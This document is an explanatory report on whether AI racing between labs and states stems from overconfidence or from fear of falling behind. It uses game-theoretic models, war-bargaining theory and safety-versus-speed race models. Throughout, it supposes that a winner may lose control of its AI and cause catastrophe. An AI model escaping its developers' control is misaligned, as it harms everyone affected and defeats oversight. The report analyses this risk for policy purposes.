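# Whether AI racing is driven more by overconfidence or by fear of falling behind

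## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

AI racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than a company or state would if it had no rival. For example, a company is racing if it tests a new model for two weeks but would have taken two months with no competitor close behind.

Four people who run leading AI companies, and who are competing to build more capable systems, have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, lists their estimates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the probability of disaster at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind "definitely non-zero".

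One explanation for AI racing is overconfidence, where each actor thinks it is more likely to come first than the evidence supports. If both sides think they are likely to win, so that their estimated chances add up to more than 100%, this is called mutual optimism. The other explanation is fear of falling behind, where an actor races to avoid the losses it expects if a rival gains a lead. Such an actor may race even if it thinks its own chances are poor. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes this view, arguing that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but are each more afraid of the other getting it first. The distinction matters for slowing a race because better estimates of the odds may restrain an overconfident actor without changing the behavior of one driven by fear.

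### Why a sure half should beat a gamble

The case for suspecting overconfidence starts from the fact that extra money matters less to people the more they already have. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applied this to AI in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and in a 2024 essay with the same title.

Drexler starts with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, where one party's gain is the other's loss. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but a party that takes 90% of the new total still leaves the other worse off than before. If AI multiplies the stock a thousandfold, even the party left with 10% is far richer than it was. Seen from today, raising one's share of that total from 50% to 90% looks small compared with the gain from reaching it at all. Trying to take 90% also risks a conflict that could destroy the gain for everyone.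 Drexler concludes that each side does best to aim for a division the others find reasonably fair. A guaranteed share is a secured part of the gains, accepted instead of gambling on getting most of them.

How confident would an actor have to be to turn one down? Suppose it can have a sure half, or it can enter a race that pays 90% to the winner and 10% to the loser. (The arithmetic here and below is the report's own, not Drexler's.) With logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, an actor with a chance *p* of winning should race only if

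*p* ln 0.9 + (1 − *p*) ln 0.1 > ln 0.5,

which works out to *p* > ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73%. The table gives the same threshold for two other attitudes to wealth. It also gives the value of the race to an actor with only a 20% chance, expressed as the sure share that the actor would find equally good.

| How the actor values extra wealth | Chance of winning needed to turn down a sure half | Worth of the race at a 20% chance |
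|---|---|---|
| Linear: every extra unit counts the same | 50% | 26% |
| Logarithmic: every doubling counts the same | 73% | 16% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2: every doubling counts half as much as the one before | 90% | 12% |

An actor with logarithmic utility turns down a secured half only if it puts its chance of winning the race at 73% or more. If two such rivals both turn it down, their estimates add up to at least 146%, so at least one of them is overconfident. The same is true with linear utility, since each must still put its chance above 50%. But one actor's refusal doesn't show that it is overconfident, because a leader (the actor currently ahead) whose chance really is 80% would be right to refuse a half. With logarithmic utility, that leader would settle for a secured share of about 58%, and its rival for about 16%, so there is still a division that both prefer to racing.

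The size of the total doesn't affect this calculation, which is a problem for an argument from abundance. Logarithmic utility depends only on ratios, so a 90% share is better than a 50% share by the same amount whether the economy grows by half or a thousandfold. Drexler concedes the point in a footnote to the essay. On a logarithmic scale, the step from $100,000 a year to $200,000 equals the step from $100 million to $200 million, yet most people would care far more about the first. He takes this to show that preferences depend on people's starting point when they choose, and he adds that his argument needs something close to a single decision about the whole expansion. That condition is hard to meet because AI companies and governments decide model by model and budget by budget, and at each step the next gain in advantage may look as large as the last.

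Abundance does change how much there is to lose. Suppose an actor with logarithmic utility now holds half of everything and is certain it would win the 90%, but racing might wreck the expansion and leave everyone with what they have today. The actor should accept up to a 59% risk of that outcome if the economy stands to grow by half, but only up to about 8% if it stands to grow a thousandfold. This is probably the most durable part of Drexler's case, and it does not depend on anyone having misjudged who will win.

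The argument has other limits. One is that some goods are relative. Drexler thinks that growth can soften competition for status, since the rich can stay ahead of the poor while everyone lives well, but he calls the desire for power over others "problematic". In *Coercive Cooperation*, a 2025 essay, he gives mutual cooperation a payoff of 95 for each side, against 100 for a side that achieves dominance and −100 for the side it dominates. With those payoffs, guaranteed cooperation is better than fighting for dominance unless the chance of winning exceeds 97.5%. He admits that the gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an adversary. An actor that wants status or power over others can turn down a generous share even if it judges its chances accurately. Another limit is that returns to wealth may not keep diminishing as they do now. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group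 summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, notes that they may diminish less once money can buy extra time, and not only entertainments that nobody has time for.

Security is the hardest limit, as Drexler acknowledges in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement, where he writes that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn’t address security". A rival's wealth threatens nobody until the rival uses it against them, but half of a vast fortune is worth little to an actor who expects the rival to take it.

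### When nobody can guarantee the half

The calculation above assumed that someone could secure the half. Suppose instead that an actor that holds back while its rival keeps racing will end up with 5%. The actor correctly estimates its chance of winning at 20%. The last column of the table shows that the race is worth between 12% and 26% to it, depending on its attitude to wealth. Those values are all higher than 5%, so it races.

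The actor in this example doesn't need to be overconfident to race. It should race even if it is certain to lose, because the loser keeps 10% and an actor that stands aside keeps only 5%. This result depends mostly on the loser's share. If the loser kept just 2%, an actor with logarithmic utility would need about a 24% chance of winning to justify racing, so the actor in the example, with its 20% chance, should hold back. Fear therefore gives a reason to race only when losing is not much worse than staying out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the underlying worry in 2024: "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work.) His claim is about the consequences of falling behind and includes no estimate of who will win.

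One actor can hold both beliefs, and sometimes it takes both to produce a race. Suppose restraint would leave an actor with 25%. With logarithmic utility and the original 90–10 payoffs, it should race if its chance of winning exceeds about 42%. Its true chance is 35%, but it believes its chance is 45%, so it races. It would stop if it learned its true chance. Even with the wrong estimate, it would stop if restraint guaranteed it 50%, because racing would then require a chance above about 73%. In such a case it makes little sense to ask which belief was the real cause, but we can still ask which would be easier to change.

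### What counts as overconfidence, and what counts as fear

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for several errors, and *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance or chance of success. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate, whether one expects to win or to lose.

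Overestimation and overplacement do not always go together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own performance but also to believe, wrongly, that they did worse than others. They attribute this to people knowing little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's. For example, a student might expect to get 5 out of 10 questions right, but she and each of her classmates get only 2. She senses that she did badly and guesses that she got 3. She knows less about how her classmates did, so her guess for them stays closer to what she first expected, say 4. She has overestimated her own score and ranked herself too low. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, the average participant reported only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on native Amazon plants.

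Building advanced AI is hard, so a laboratory may have inflated hopes of making a powerful system work or keeping it under control, yet still be pessimistic about beating its rivals. Such a laboratory may well take too many risks without being overconfident about winning. Overplacement matters most for this explanation of racing, but Moore and Healy found that only about 5% of empirical studies of "overconfidence" had examined it, although a separate literature on "better-than-average" beliefs adds to that. Before applying general findings of overconfidence to AI races, one should check which error the researchers measured.

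In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler argues that nobody can have high, justified confidence in winning, because too much is unknown about which methods will work, what rivals have built in secret or stolen, and how AI-enabled weapons would perform against each other. If he is right, any actor nearly sure of victory is overconfident, even one that goes on to win. But the same uncertainty also increases the fear of falling behind, because an actor that can't tell whether it is ahead can't rule out that a rival is.

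An actor that fears falling behind may be worried about a rival's capability, meaning how far along the rival is and how fast it is moving. It may also be worried about the rival's intentions, meaning whether the rival would hold back if others did and what it would do with a lead. The two worries don't always go together. A government may think a rival is years behind and still dread what it would do if it caught up, and it may watch an ally pull ahead without much alarm.

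Fear can also rest on a wrong estimate. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, believed they were racing Hitler to build it. *Are you really in a race?* describes this belief as a mistake. An actor that overestimates its rival in this way underestimates its own chance of winning, which is the opposite of overconfidence, but it may still race. Showing that overconfidence drives a race therefore requires evidence that an actor overestimated its chances, not just that it misjudged them.

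### Three tests

Three questions help to separate the explanations: does the actor rate its own chances soberly, would it accept a limit that binds everyone, and does it cut corners mainly when it is losing ground? Answering yes to all three would be the clearest case of fear, and answering no to all three would be a clear case of overconfidence.

**The estimate test** is whether an actor overestimates its own chance of winning. One simple check is to add up the rivals' estimates of their own chances. If the total exceeds 100%, at least one estimate is too high, though the sum doesn't show which. Any one actor could still be overconfident if the total is below 100%. Public statements are poor evidence of these estimates, because executives are addressing investors and recruits, and politicians are addressing voters, all of whom prefer to hear that their side will win. It may also be unclear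 what an actor means by winning. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, point out that AI competition has no finish line. Two leaders who each expect to "win" could both be right if one means a commercial lead and the other means military superiority. An inflated estimate also may not affect the decision to race, since an actor that would race with a 20% chance of winning would also race with a 60% chance.

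**The restraint test** is whether an actor would accept a restraint that verifiably binds its rivals. A frightened actor should accept, since the restraint removes what it fears, while an actor that is sure of winning should refuse, since accepting means giving up a prize. But an actor that expects its rivals never to stop risks little by offering to stop if they do. Refusals are also ambiguous. A fearful actor may doubt that anyone can verify the limits, and Drexler argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that states tend to dismiss mutual security as technically infeasible before they weigh it. An actor that is behind may refuse a freeze that would lock in its rival's lead. Drexler also suggests that a state signals possible hostile intent, which is neither overconfidence nor fear, if it understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it. Some actors may simply want the technology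 soon, whatever their rivals do. Acceptance can also mislead, because a confident leader may welcome a pause out of worry about accidents.

**One test is whether an actor takes more risks when ahead or when behind.** Fear of falling behind should affect an actor most when it is losing ground, whereas an actor driven by confidence should press on when victory looks close and become more willing to settle as its prospects fade. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired players chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Players who were behind made more unsafe choices, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and was statistically significant in only some versions of it.

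Even a firm result of that kind would not establish the motive. When the winner takes nearly everything, a player who is behind has good reason to gamble even if it feels no fear, and it may be gambling because it overrates its chance of catching up. Leaders' motives are no easier to infer. A leader that speeds up may be afraid of losing its lead, while one that overrates its lead may relax and spend more time on safety, so its overconfidence slows the race. Actors also respond to the position they believe they hold, and a company can think it is behind when it is ahead.

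## What theories of war and arms races say about optimism and fear

People who think nobody can leave an AI race usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses a simple model to argue that this description fits only while the danger is small. The same model can also show how overconfidence and fear would each affect a race.

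### One race, three games

Two sides each decide whether to race or to pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each scores 0. If somebody builds advanced AI and keeps control of it, the side that got there first scores +1 and the other scores −1. If the winner loses control of its AI, both score −9. When both race, each has an even chance of coming first. (The structure comes from the post, but the numbers and the calculations below are the report's own.)

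Suppose the winner has a 5% chance of losing control. A side that races alone has a 95% chance of +1 and a 5% chance of −9, which averages 0.50. If both race, the possible win and the possible loss cancel out, so only the risk of catastrophe remains and the average is −0.45. A side that pauses while its rival races averages −1.40. The table repeats the calculation for a 20% chance of catastrophe.

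| What happens | Value to a side at a 5% chance of catastrophe | Value at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It pauses and its rival races | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, yet both sides would rather have 0 than −0.45. At 20%, it is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will, and to race if it is not. Both sides would then keep a promise to pause without any threat of punishment, as long as each believed the other's promise. The game changes from one type to the other at 10%, where racing alone is worth 0.

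Overconfidence affects the value of mutual racing. If a side puts its own chance of winning at *p* and the chance of catastrophe at *q*, it values mutual racing at

(1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1) − 9*q*.

With *q* at 5%, this is above 0 once *p* exceeds about 74%, which is close to the 73% needed to refuse a guaranteed half only by coincidence. A side this confident is in deadlock, meaning that it prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. It would refuse a pause even if its rival's compliance were guaranteed. If both sides are this confident, their estimates add up to at least 147%, a clear case of mutual optimism.

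Correcting their estimates would not stop this race, though. If the danger is 5%, a side with any chance of winning does better by racing when its rival races, and it wins outright if the rival pauses. But accurate estimates would make both sides willing to sign an enforceable agreement.

When the chance of catastrophe is above 10%, even a side certain to win a contested race would prefer a mutual pause, because certain victory is worth the same as racing alone, and racing alone is worse than a mutual pause. No belief about winning can therefore produce deadlock. If two sides race anyway, either they lack assurance that the other will pause or they underestimate the danger, which is a different mistake from overestimating their chance of winning.

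Beliefs about winning still matter in the stag hunt, because they affect how sure a side must be that its rival will pause before it pauses too. At a 20% danger, racing leaves a side 0.80 better off than pausing if its rival races (−1.80 instead of −2.60) and 1.00 worse off if its rival pauses. It should therefore pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. For a side that puts its own chance of winning at 80%, that threshold rises to 56%. Overconfidence can thus prevent a pause that both sides would prefer, even though it can't make either of them prefer the race.

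### How far this depends on the payoffs

The 10% crossover is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the cost of catastrophe, here 1 ÷ (1 + 9). Hunter Ash, a writer whom the post quotes, claims that deterrence between AI rivals fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%", because a side that has held back can't retaliate once its rival has succeeded. In this model, the crossover reaches 50% only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the crossover falls to 1%. The crossover could also be higher than 10%. A reader commented under the post that building advanced AI quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who scored winning at +9 for that reason would have a crossover of 50%.

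The score for losing doesn't affect the crossover, because neither side loses when both pause, but it does affect how much trust a pause requires. If losing scored −5, a side facing a 20% danger would pause only if it were at least 71% sure that its rival would too. Ash's worry is therefore a good reason to demand strong assurance, but it doesn't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

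If losing is harmless, deadlock, in which both sides prefer racing to a mutual pause, can arise even when neither side is mistaken. Suppose the loser scores 0 because it shares in the technology later. With a 5% chance of disaster and even odds of winning, mutual racing is worth 0.025, slightly more than a mutual pause.

A race can also look like a deadlock in each round but a dilemma over its whole length. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, players get 2 each in a round when both choose unsafe development and 1 each when both choose safe development. Over the full race, two players who always play safe can expect 59 each, while two who never do can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Unsafe play therefore leaves both worse off once the accumulated risk of disaster passes about 13%. A company that judges each release separately might never notice that its accumulated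 risk had passed that level.

The most questionable assumption in the worked game is that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. It implies that a side that pauses while its rival races doesn't change the danger, so the cost of catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. At a 20% risk, racing against a racing rival beats pausing by 0.80 whether catastrophe scores −9 or −900. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the threshold for deploying advanced AI stays the same however costly the disaster would be. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a rival can strike back and the threshold for attacking first rises with the damage a war would do.

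Suppose instead that each racing side's AI has its own independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, whichever comes first. If both race, the combined chance is 36% and mutual racing is worth −3.24. Pausing while the other side races is worth −2.60, so fear of falling behind no longer justifies racing. Overconfidence now matters more. At 15% per side, an actor with even odds of winning should pause even if its rival races, but an actor that puts its chance of winning above about 71% would race. At that level of risk, a lower estimate of its chances could stop an overconfident actor from racing without any agreement. The relative importance of fear and overconfidence therefore depends heavily on whether a second racer adds to the danger or only changes whose AI creates it.

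Other models also find that the type of game depends on the payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a state that pauses can still win, though less often. Applying the paper's formulas to equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, gives three ranges. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, mutual racing is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

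The outcome can differ when the states are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good. The leader then pauses, because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard (the actor currently behind) races to take its one chance. Roussel and colleagues' paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

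Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe the race as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing to build it, a race also makes war between great powers more likely. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries are more likely to speed up when the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste, and that cooperation becomes more stable when it doesn't. But they assume that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks, so the two can't both expect to win.

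### Mutual optimism as a cause of war

Scholars of war have argued for decades about what happens when both sides do expect victory. The historian Geoffrey Blainey claimed in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), the political scientist Dominic Johnson gave a psychological reason for such disagreements. People tend to overrate their own abilities and their control over events, and he argued that leaders do the same when they decide whether to fight. (Researchers have since tested the idea in wargame experiments.)

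The strongest challenge to this explanation starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and State A has a 60% chance of winning a war that would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would be better off with any division that gives A between 50 and 70. Optimism can leave no such division. If A thinks its chance is 80% and B thinks its own is 60%, they expect 70 and 50 from fighting, and no division of 100 satisfies both. A little optimism isn't enough, because the two estimates must add up to more than 120%, which is 100% plus the combined damage from war. The 147% in the worked game is so high for the same reason, since racing exposes both sides to the risk of catastrophe.

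Rational leaders who disagree because they know different things could share their information and avoid a war. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that they may go on disagreeing because each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. A state that admits weakness gets a worse deal, and one that reveals a secret weapon may help its enemy counter it. AI developers face a similar problem, since a laboratory might have to show rivals how it got ahead to prove its lead.

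In 2007 the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued that mutual optimism can't cause war between rational states. If both sides know they are about to fight, each should ask why the other is willing, and lower its estimate of its own chance of winning.

A card game shows the reasoning. Two players each draw a card from a set numbered 1 to 10. They can split a pot of 100 evenly or, if both agree, compare cards. If they compare, the higher card takes the pot and each player pays 10, so a player needs more than a 60% chance of winning to want to compare. Based on the odds alone, a player would want to compare with a 7 or higher, since a 7 beats six of the nine other cards. But the rival will also agree only with a 7 or higher, so a player holding the 7 would face an 8, 9 or 10 and should decline. A player with an 8 would then face only a 9 or 10 and should decline too, as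 should a player with a 9, who would face only the 10. No one will agree to compare with the player holding the 10, so the players always split the pot.

Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied that this result depends on letting either player impose the even split on a rival who would rather fight. States don't have that power, because one country can attack whether or not the other agrees. In ordinary bargaining models, a state that is unsure of its rival's strength may demand a large share and accept some risk that a strong rival will fight. War then comes from the two sides' conflicting estimates, even though both are rational.

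AI racing is closer to the situation that Slantchev and Tarar describe, since a company or government can race without anyone's consent and no rival can make it pause. Fey and Ramsay's reasoning still partly applies, because an actor that sees a rival spending heavily should ask what the rival knows. But the rival may be spending out of fear, in which case its spending is weak evidence of its strength. So when one side races out of fear, the other side's overconfidence can go uncorrected.

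The whole debate also assumes that people with the same information reach the same conclusion. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner points out that sports pundits who see the same matches and statistics still predict different winners. If leaders are like pundits, sharing information would reduce mutual optimism but not end it.

### How fear can feed on itself

The political scientist Robert Jervis described how two states that want only security can still become enemies. In his spiral model, one state arms to protect itself. Its rival can't tell whether the new weapons are for defense or attack, so it assumes the worst and arms in response. The first state knows it meant no harm, so it takes the response as proof of hostility. The states arm because they misjudge each other's intentions, and this can happen even if neither thinks it would win a war.

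*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five papers on such problems, commissioned by the research organization RAND and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps argues in her paper that AI makes the spiral worse. States can count missiles, but progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders struggle to assess. Private companies also do much of the leading work, so a rival may mistake a commercial decision for government policy.

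Fearon argued in a 1995 article that mutual suspicion among states without a world government isn't enough to explain war, because suspicious states would still gain from a deal that spares them the damage of fighting. A theory that attributes war to fear also has to explain what stops them from making that deal.

Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, supplied part of an answer by turning the spiral into a formal game. In Kydd's version, a state doesn't know whether its rival would return its restraint or take advantage of it, and it revises its opinion as it watches what the rival does. The worked game can show how this leads to a race. At a 20% danger, a side will pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. Suppose it begins by thinking there is a 60% chance that the rival is trustworthy and would pause. Then the rival announces a huge new data center. An untrustworthy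 rival would certainly build one, and a trustworthy but nervous rival would do so half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rival is trustworthy falls to

(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) = 43%,

which is just too low, so the side races. If the rival was trustworthy all along, it now has evidence of the same kind against the first side. Nobody in this example has overrated its own strength or reasoned badly. A correct estimate of who is ahead would not help, but evidence that only a trustworthy rival would provide could.

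### When nobody can promise to behave later

In his 1995 article, Fearon identified the commitment problem as the other main cause of war between rational states. Two sides can know the exact balance of strength and trust each other's present intentions, but still fail to reach a bargain they both want because one of them could not be trusted to keep it later.

In the earlier example, the territory is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10. State A has a 60% chance of winning today, so fighting now would get it 50 on average. Both states know that B will get a new weapon that cuts A's chance to 10%. Once B has it, B can expect 80 from a war and A can expect nothing, so B will reject any deal that leaves A with more than 20. B would promise today to leave A with 50 forever to avoid a war, but A knows that B will have no reason to keep the promise once it has the weapon. If B will get the weapon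 soon, A does better by attacking now.

The same reasoning applies if the weapon is advanced AI. The laggard has a motive to do whatever it takes to catch up, or to sabotage the leader, and the leader has a motive to speed up because it can't trust the laggard to be generous after overtaking. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, applies Fearon's two causes to superintelligence and concludes that both, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. In the model, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other.

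Better estimates can even make the problem worse. If A had underestimated the new weapon, it might have stayed at peace. A laggard that learns exactly how far behind it is, and how fast the gap is growing, may decide that it has to act immediately. This kind of fear depends most on how large the shift in power would be and how badly the stronger side could then treat the weaker one.

### How much a state would lose by coming second

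Thirty years after his article on war, Fearon took up that question in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that coming second would harm a nuclear-armed state much less than many people fear. North Korea's economy is tiny next to those of the United States, China or South Korea, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion and have kept the United States from coercing it into giving them up. If a huge advantage in wealth and conventional forces can't overcome a small nuclear arsenal, Fearon sees little reason to think an advantage in AI could.

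To escape this, the winner of an AI race would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defense against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work together, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. A missile defense would not stop bombs delivered other ways, such as by smuggling or underwater drone. The weaker side would also have time to respond with decoys and new delivery methods. Fearon concludes that there is "less reason to take costly or extreme policy measures" out of fear that China will get there first.

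If Fearon is right, winning takes less from the loser than the worked game assumes. If winning scored +0.2 and losing −0.2, the crossover from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt would fall from a 10% chance of catastrophe to about 2%, so restraint would be easier to sustain. But if the winner also kept a large economic gain that it didn't take from anyone, winning would still be worth +1 while losing would be mild, and both sides might prefer to race when the danger was low. Fearon's argument therefore weakens fear of conquest as a reason to race, but not commercial ambition.

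His argument also doesn't cover countries without nuclear weapons, or companies, which can go bankrupt whatever weapons their governments have. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state seize territory at the margins, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example. If AI weakened existing nuclear forces, states would build new ones to restore the balance, and those would bring their own risks. He is more worried about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological weapons or spread distrust.

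Even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, leaders may not believe him. Karl Mueller's chapter stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect from the technology, whatever the facts are. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has the same motive for a preventive attack as one that is right. Mueller mentions Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He also lists hubris and perceived invincibility, alongside insecurity, among the motives an AI race could create.

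Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what advanced AI will do for its military power. He doubts that the US government can control that message, because companies have strong incentives to exaggerate in order to attract investment. He adds that Chinese leaders may not want to stop American progress. They might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work and then use the results more effectively. A country following that strategy would have less to fear from coming second than the commitment problem suggests.

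Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, takes the fear of a sudden loss more seriously. In his chapter, he warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first, even with incomplete information, if it believed a rival could soon neutralize its nuclear weapons. The Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines and shared ideas about deterrence, but the balance in AI could shift within weeks or months. Brundage also considers the pace of competition itself dangerous because it tempts companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

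Kreps draws nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is the long one before general AI arrives, when nobody knows what anyone else has, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Her argument relies on a large assumption, that governments and competing companies can see enough of each other's progress to update their expectations. Yet she also admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. If racing makes everyone more secretive, a faster race would shorten the dangerous period but increase the uncertainty during it.

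Whether a stag hunt ends in restraint also depends on whether rivals can see enough of each other. In their chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are pessimistic about this for AI. Civilian and military AI look almost the same and are used throughout the economy, so an inspector who could verify a limit would also learn a country's military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections pose less of a problem, because a nuclear power plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that, instead of limiting AI itself, would keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example with special hardware or digital watermarks.

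Brundage thinks verifying limits on the most advanced systems is feasible. Training them takes large numbers of specialized chips, which a few companies make, and data centers that are hard to hide. Inspectors could ask a country to account for how it used most of its computing power, leaving an unexplained part small enough for its rivals to tolerate. He concedes that knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for, and that the methods for checking need much more research.

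## What mathematical models of AI races say about beliefs

The games in the last section let each side either race or pause, but developers also choose how carefully to race. If a laboratory's engineers spend three months on safety tests, they can't spend that time making its next model more capable, so the laboratory may lose the lead by being careful. Several researchers have modeled this trade-off between safety and speed, and their formulas can also show what happens when an actor misjudges its own position or its rival's.

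### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.75 has a 25% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

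A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5 it is worth half as much as the team's own success. Enmity is the closest thing in the model to fear of falling behind, because it measures how much a team loses when a rival wins.

Setting the maximum capability at 2 in the paper's formulas gives these risks of disaster:

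| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more knowledge all make the race more dangerous.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and neither knows anything about capabilities, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would win about 55% of the time, but its chance of winning without a disaster would fall to 49%. Since neither team gains by cutting corners, both keep their safety at 1.

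A team that knows only its own capability does best to choose a safety level equal to half that capability. A strong team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75, while a weak team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2 because it has little hope of winning otherwise. The stronger team always wins, so the risk is very high only when both teams are weak.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader only has to stay ahead of the laggard, so it can use its whole lead for safety. A leader at 1.5 facing a rival at 0.6 can choose a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10% risk of disaster. If the rival is at 1.2, the leader can choose only 0.3, and the risk is 70%. Without knowing its rival's capability, the same leader would have run a 25% risk in both cases. Knowing it therefore lowers the risk when the teams are far apart but raises it sharply when they are close. Close races have the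 larger effect on average risk because two teams are more likely to be near each other than to both be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the top row of the table. Developers knew how much money and talent they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. If so, learning how to turn resources into capability would have moved them into a more dangerous row, even if teams disliked their rivals no more than before.

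### When a team is wrong about where it stands

The teams in this model have correct information, but the same formulas can be applied to mistaken teams. Suppose each of two teams has information only about its own capability and unknowingly overrates it by 20%. Each takes more safety precautions because it thinks it is strong enough to do so, and the risk of disaster falls from 33% to 23%. If both underrate themselves by 20%, the risk rises to 47%.

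Overconfidence about winning makes this race safer because only strong teams can take precautions and still have a good chance of winning. That may fairly describe a company with a comfortable lead. But teams in the model can't refuse to race or accept a guaranteed share, and those are the choices overconfidence is most likely to distort. The model therefore covers only how overconfident teams behave once they are racing, and can't show whether they would have agreed not to race.

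Mistakes about a rival have different effects. Suppose the leader is at 1.5 and believes its rival is at 1.2, when the rival is actually at 0.6. The leader runs a 70% risk of disaster when a 10% risk would have been enough to win. No one in this race is overconfident, and an accurate report on the rival would remove most of the danger.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, write that overestimating a rival can lead an actor to invest too much in capability and so raise the risk. They credit this point to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). But they also note that in this earlier model each side can see the other's capability, which means that nobody in it can overestimate a rival. The claim is plausible, and the leader's 70% risk shows how it could work, but it seems to be an extension of Stafford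 and colleagues' model rather than one of its results.

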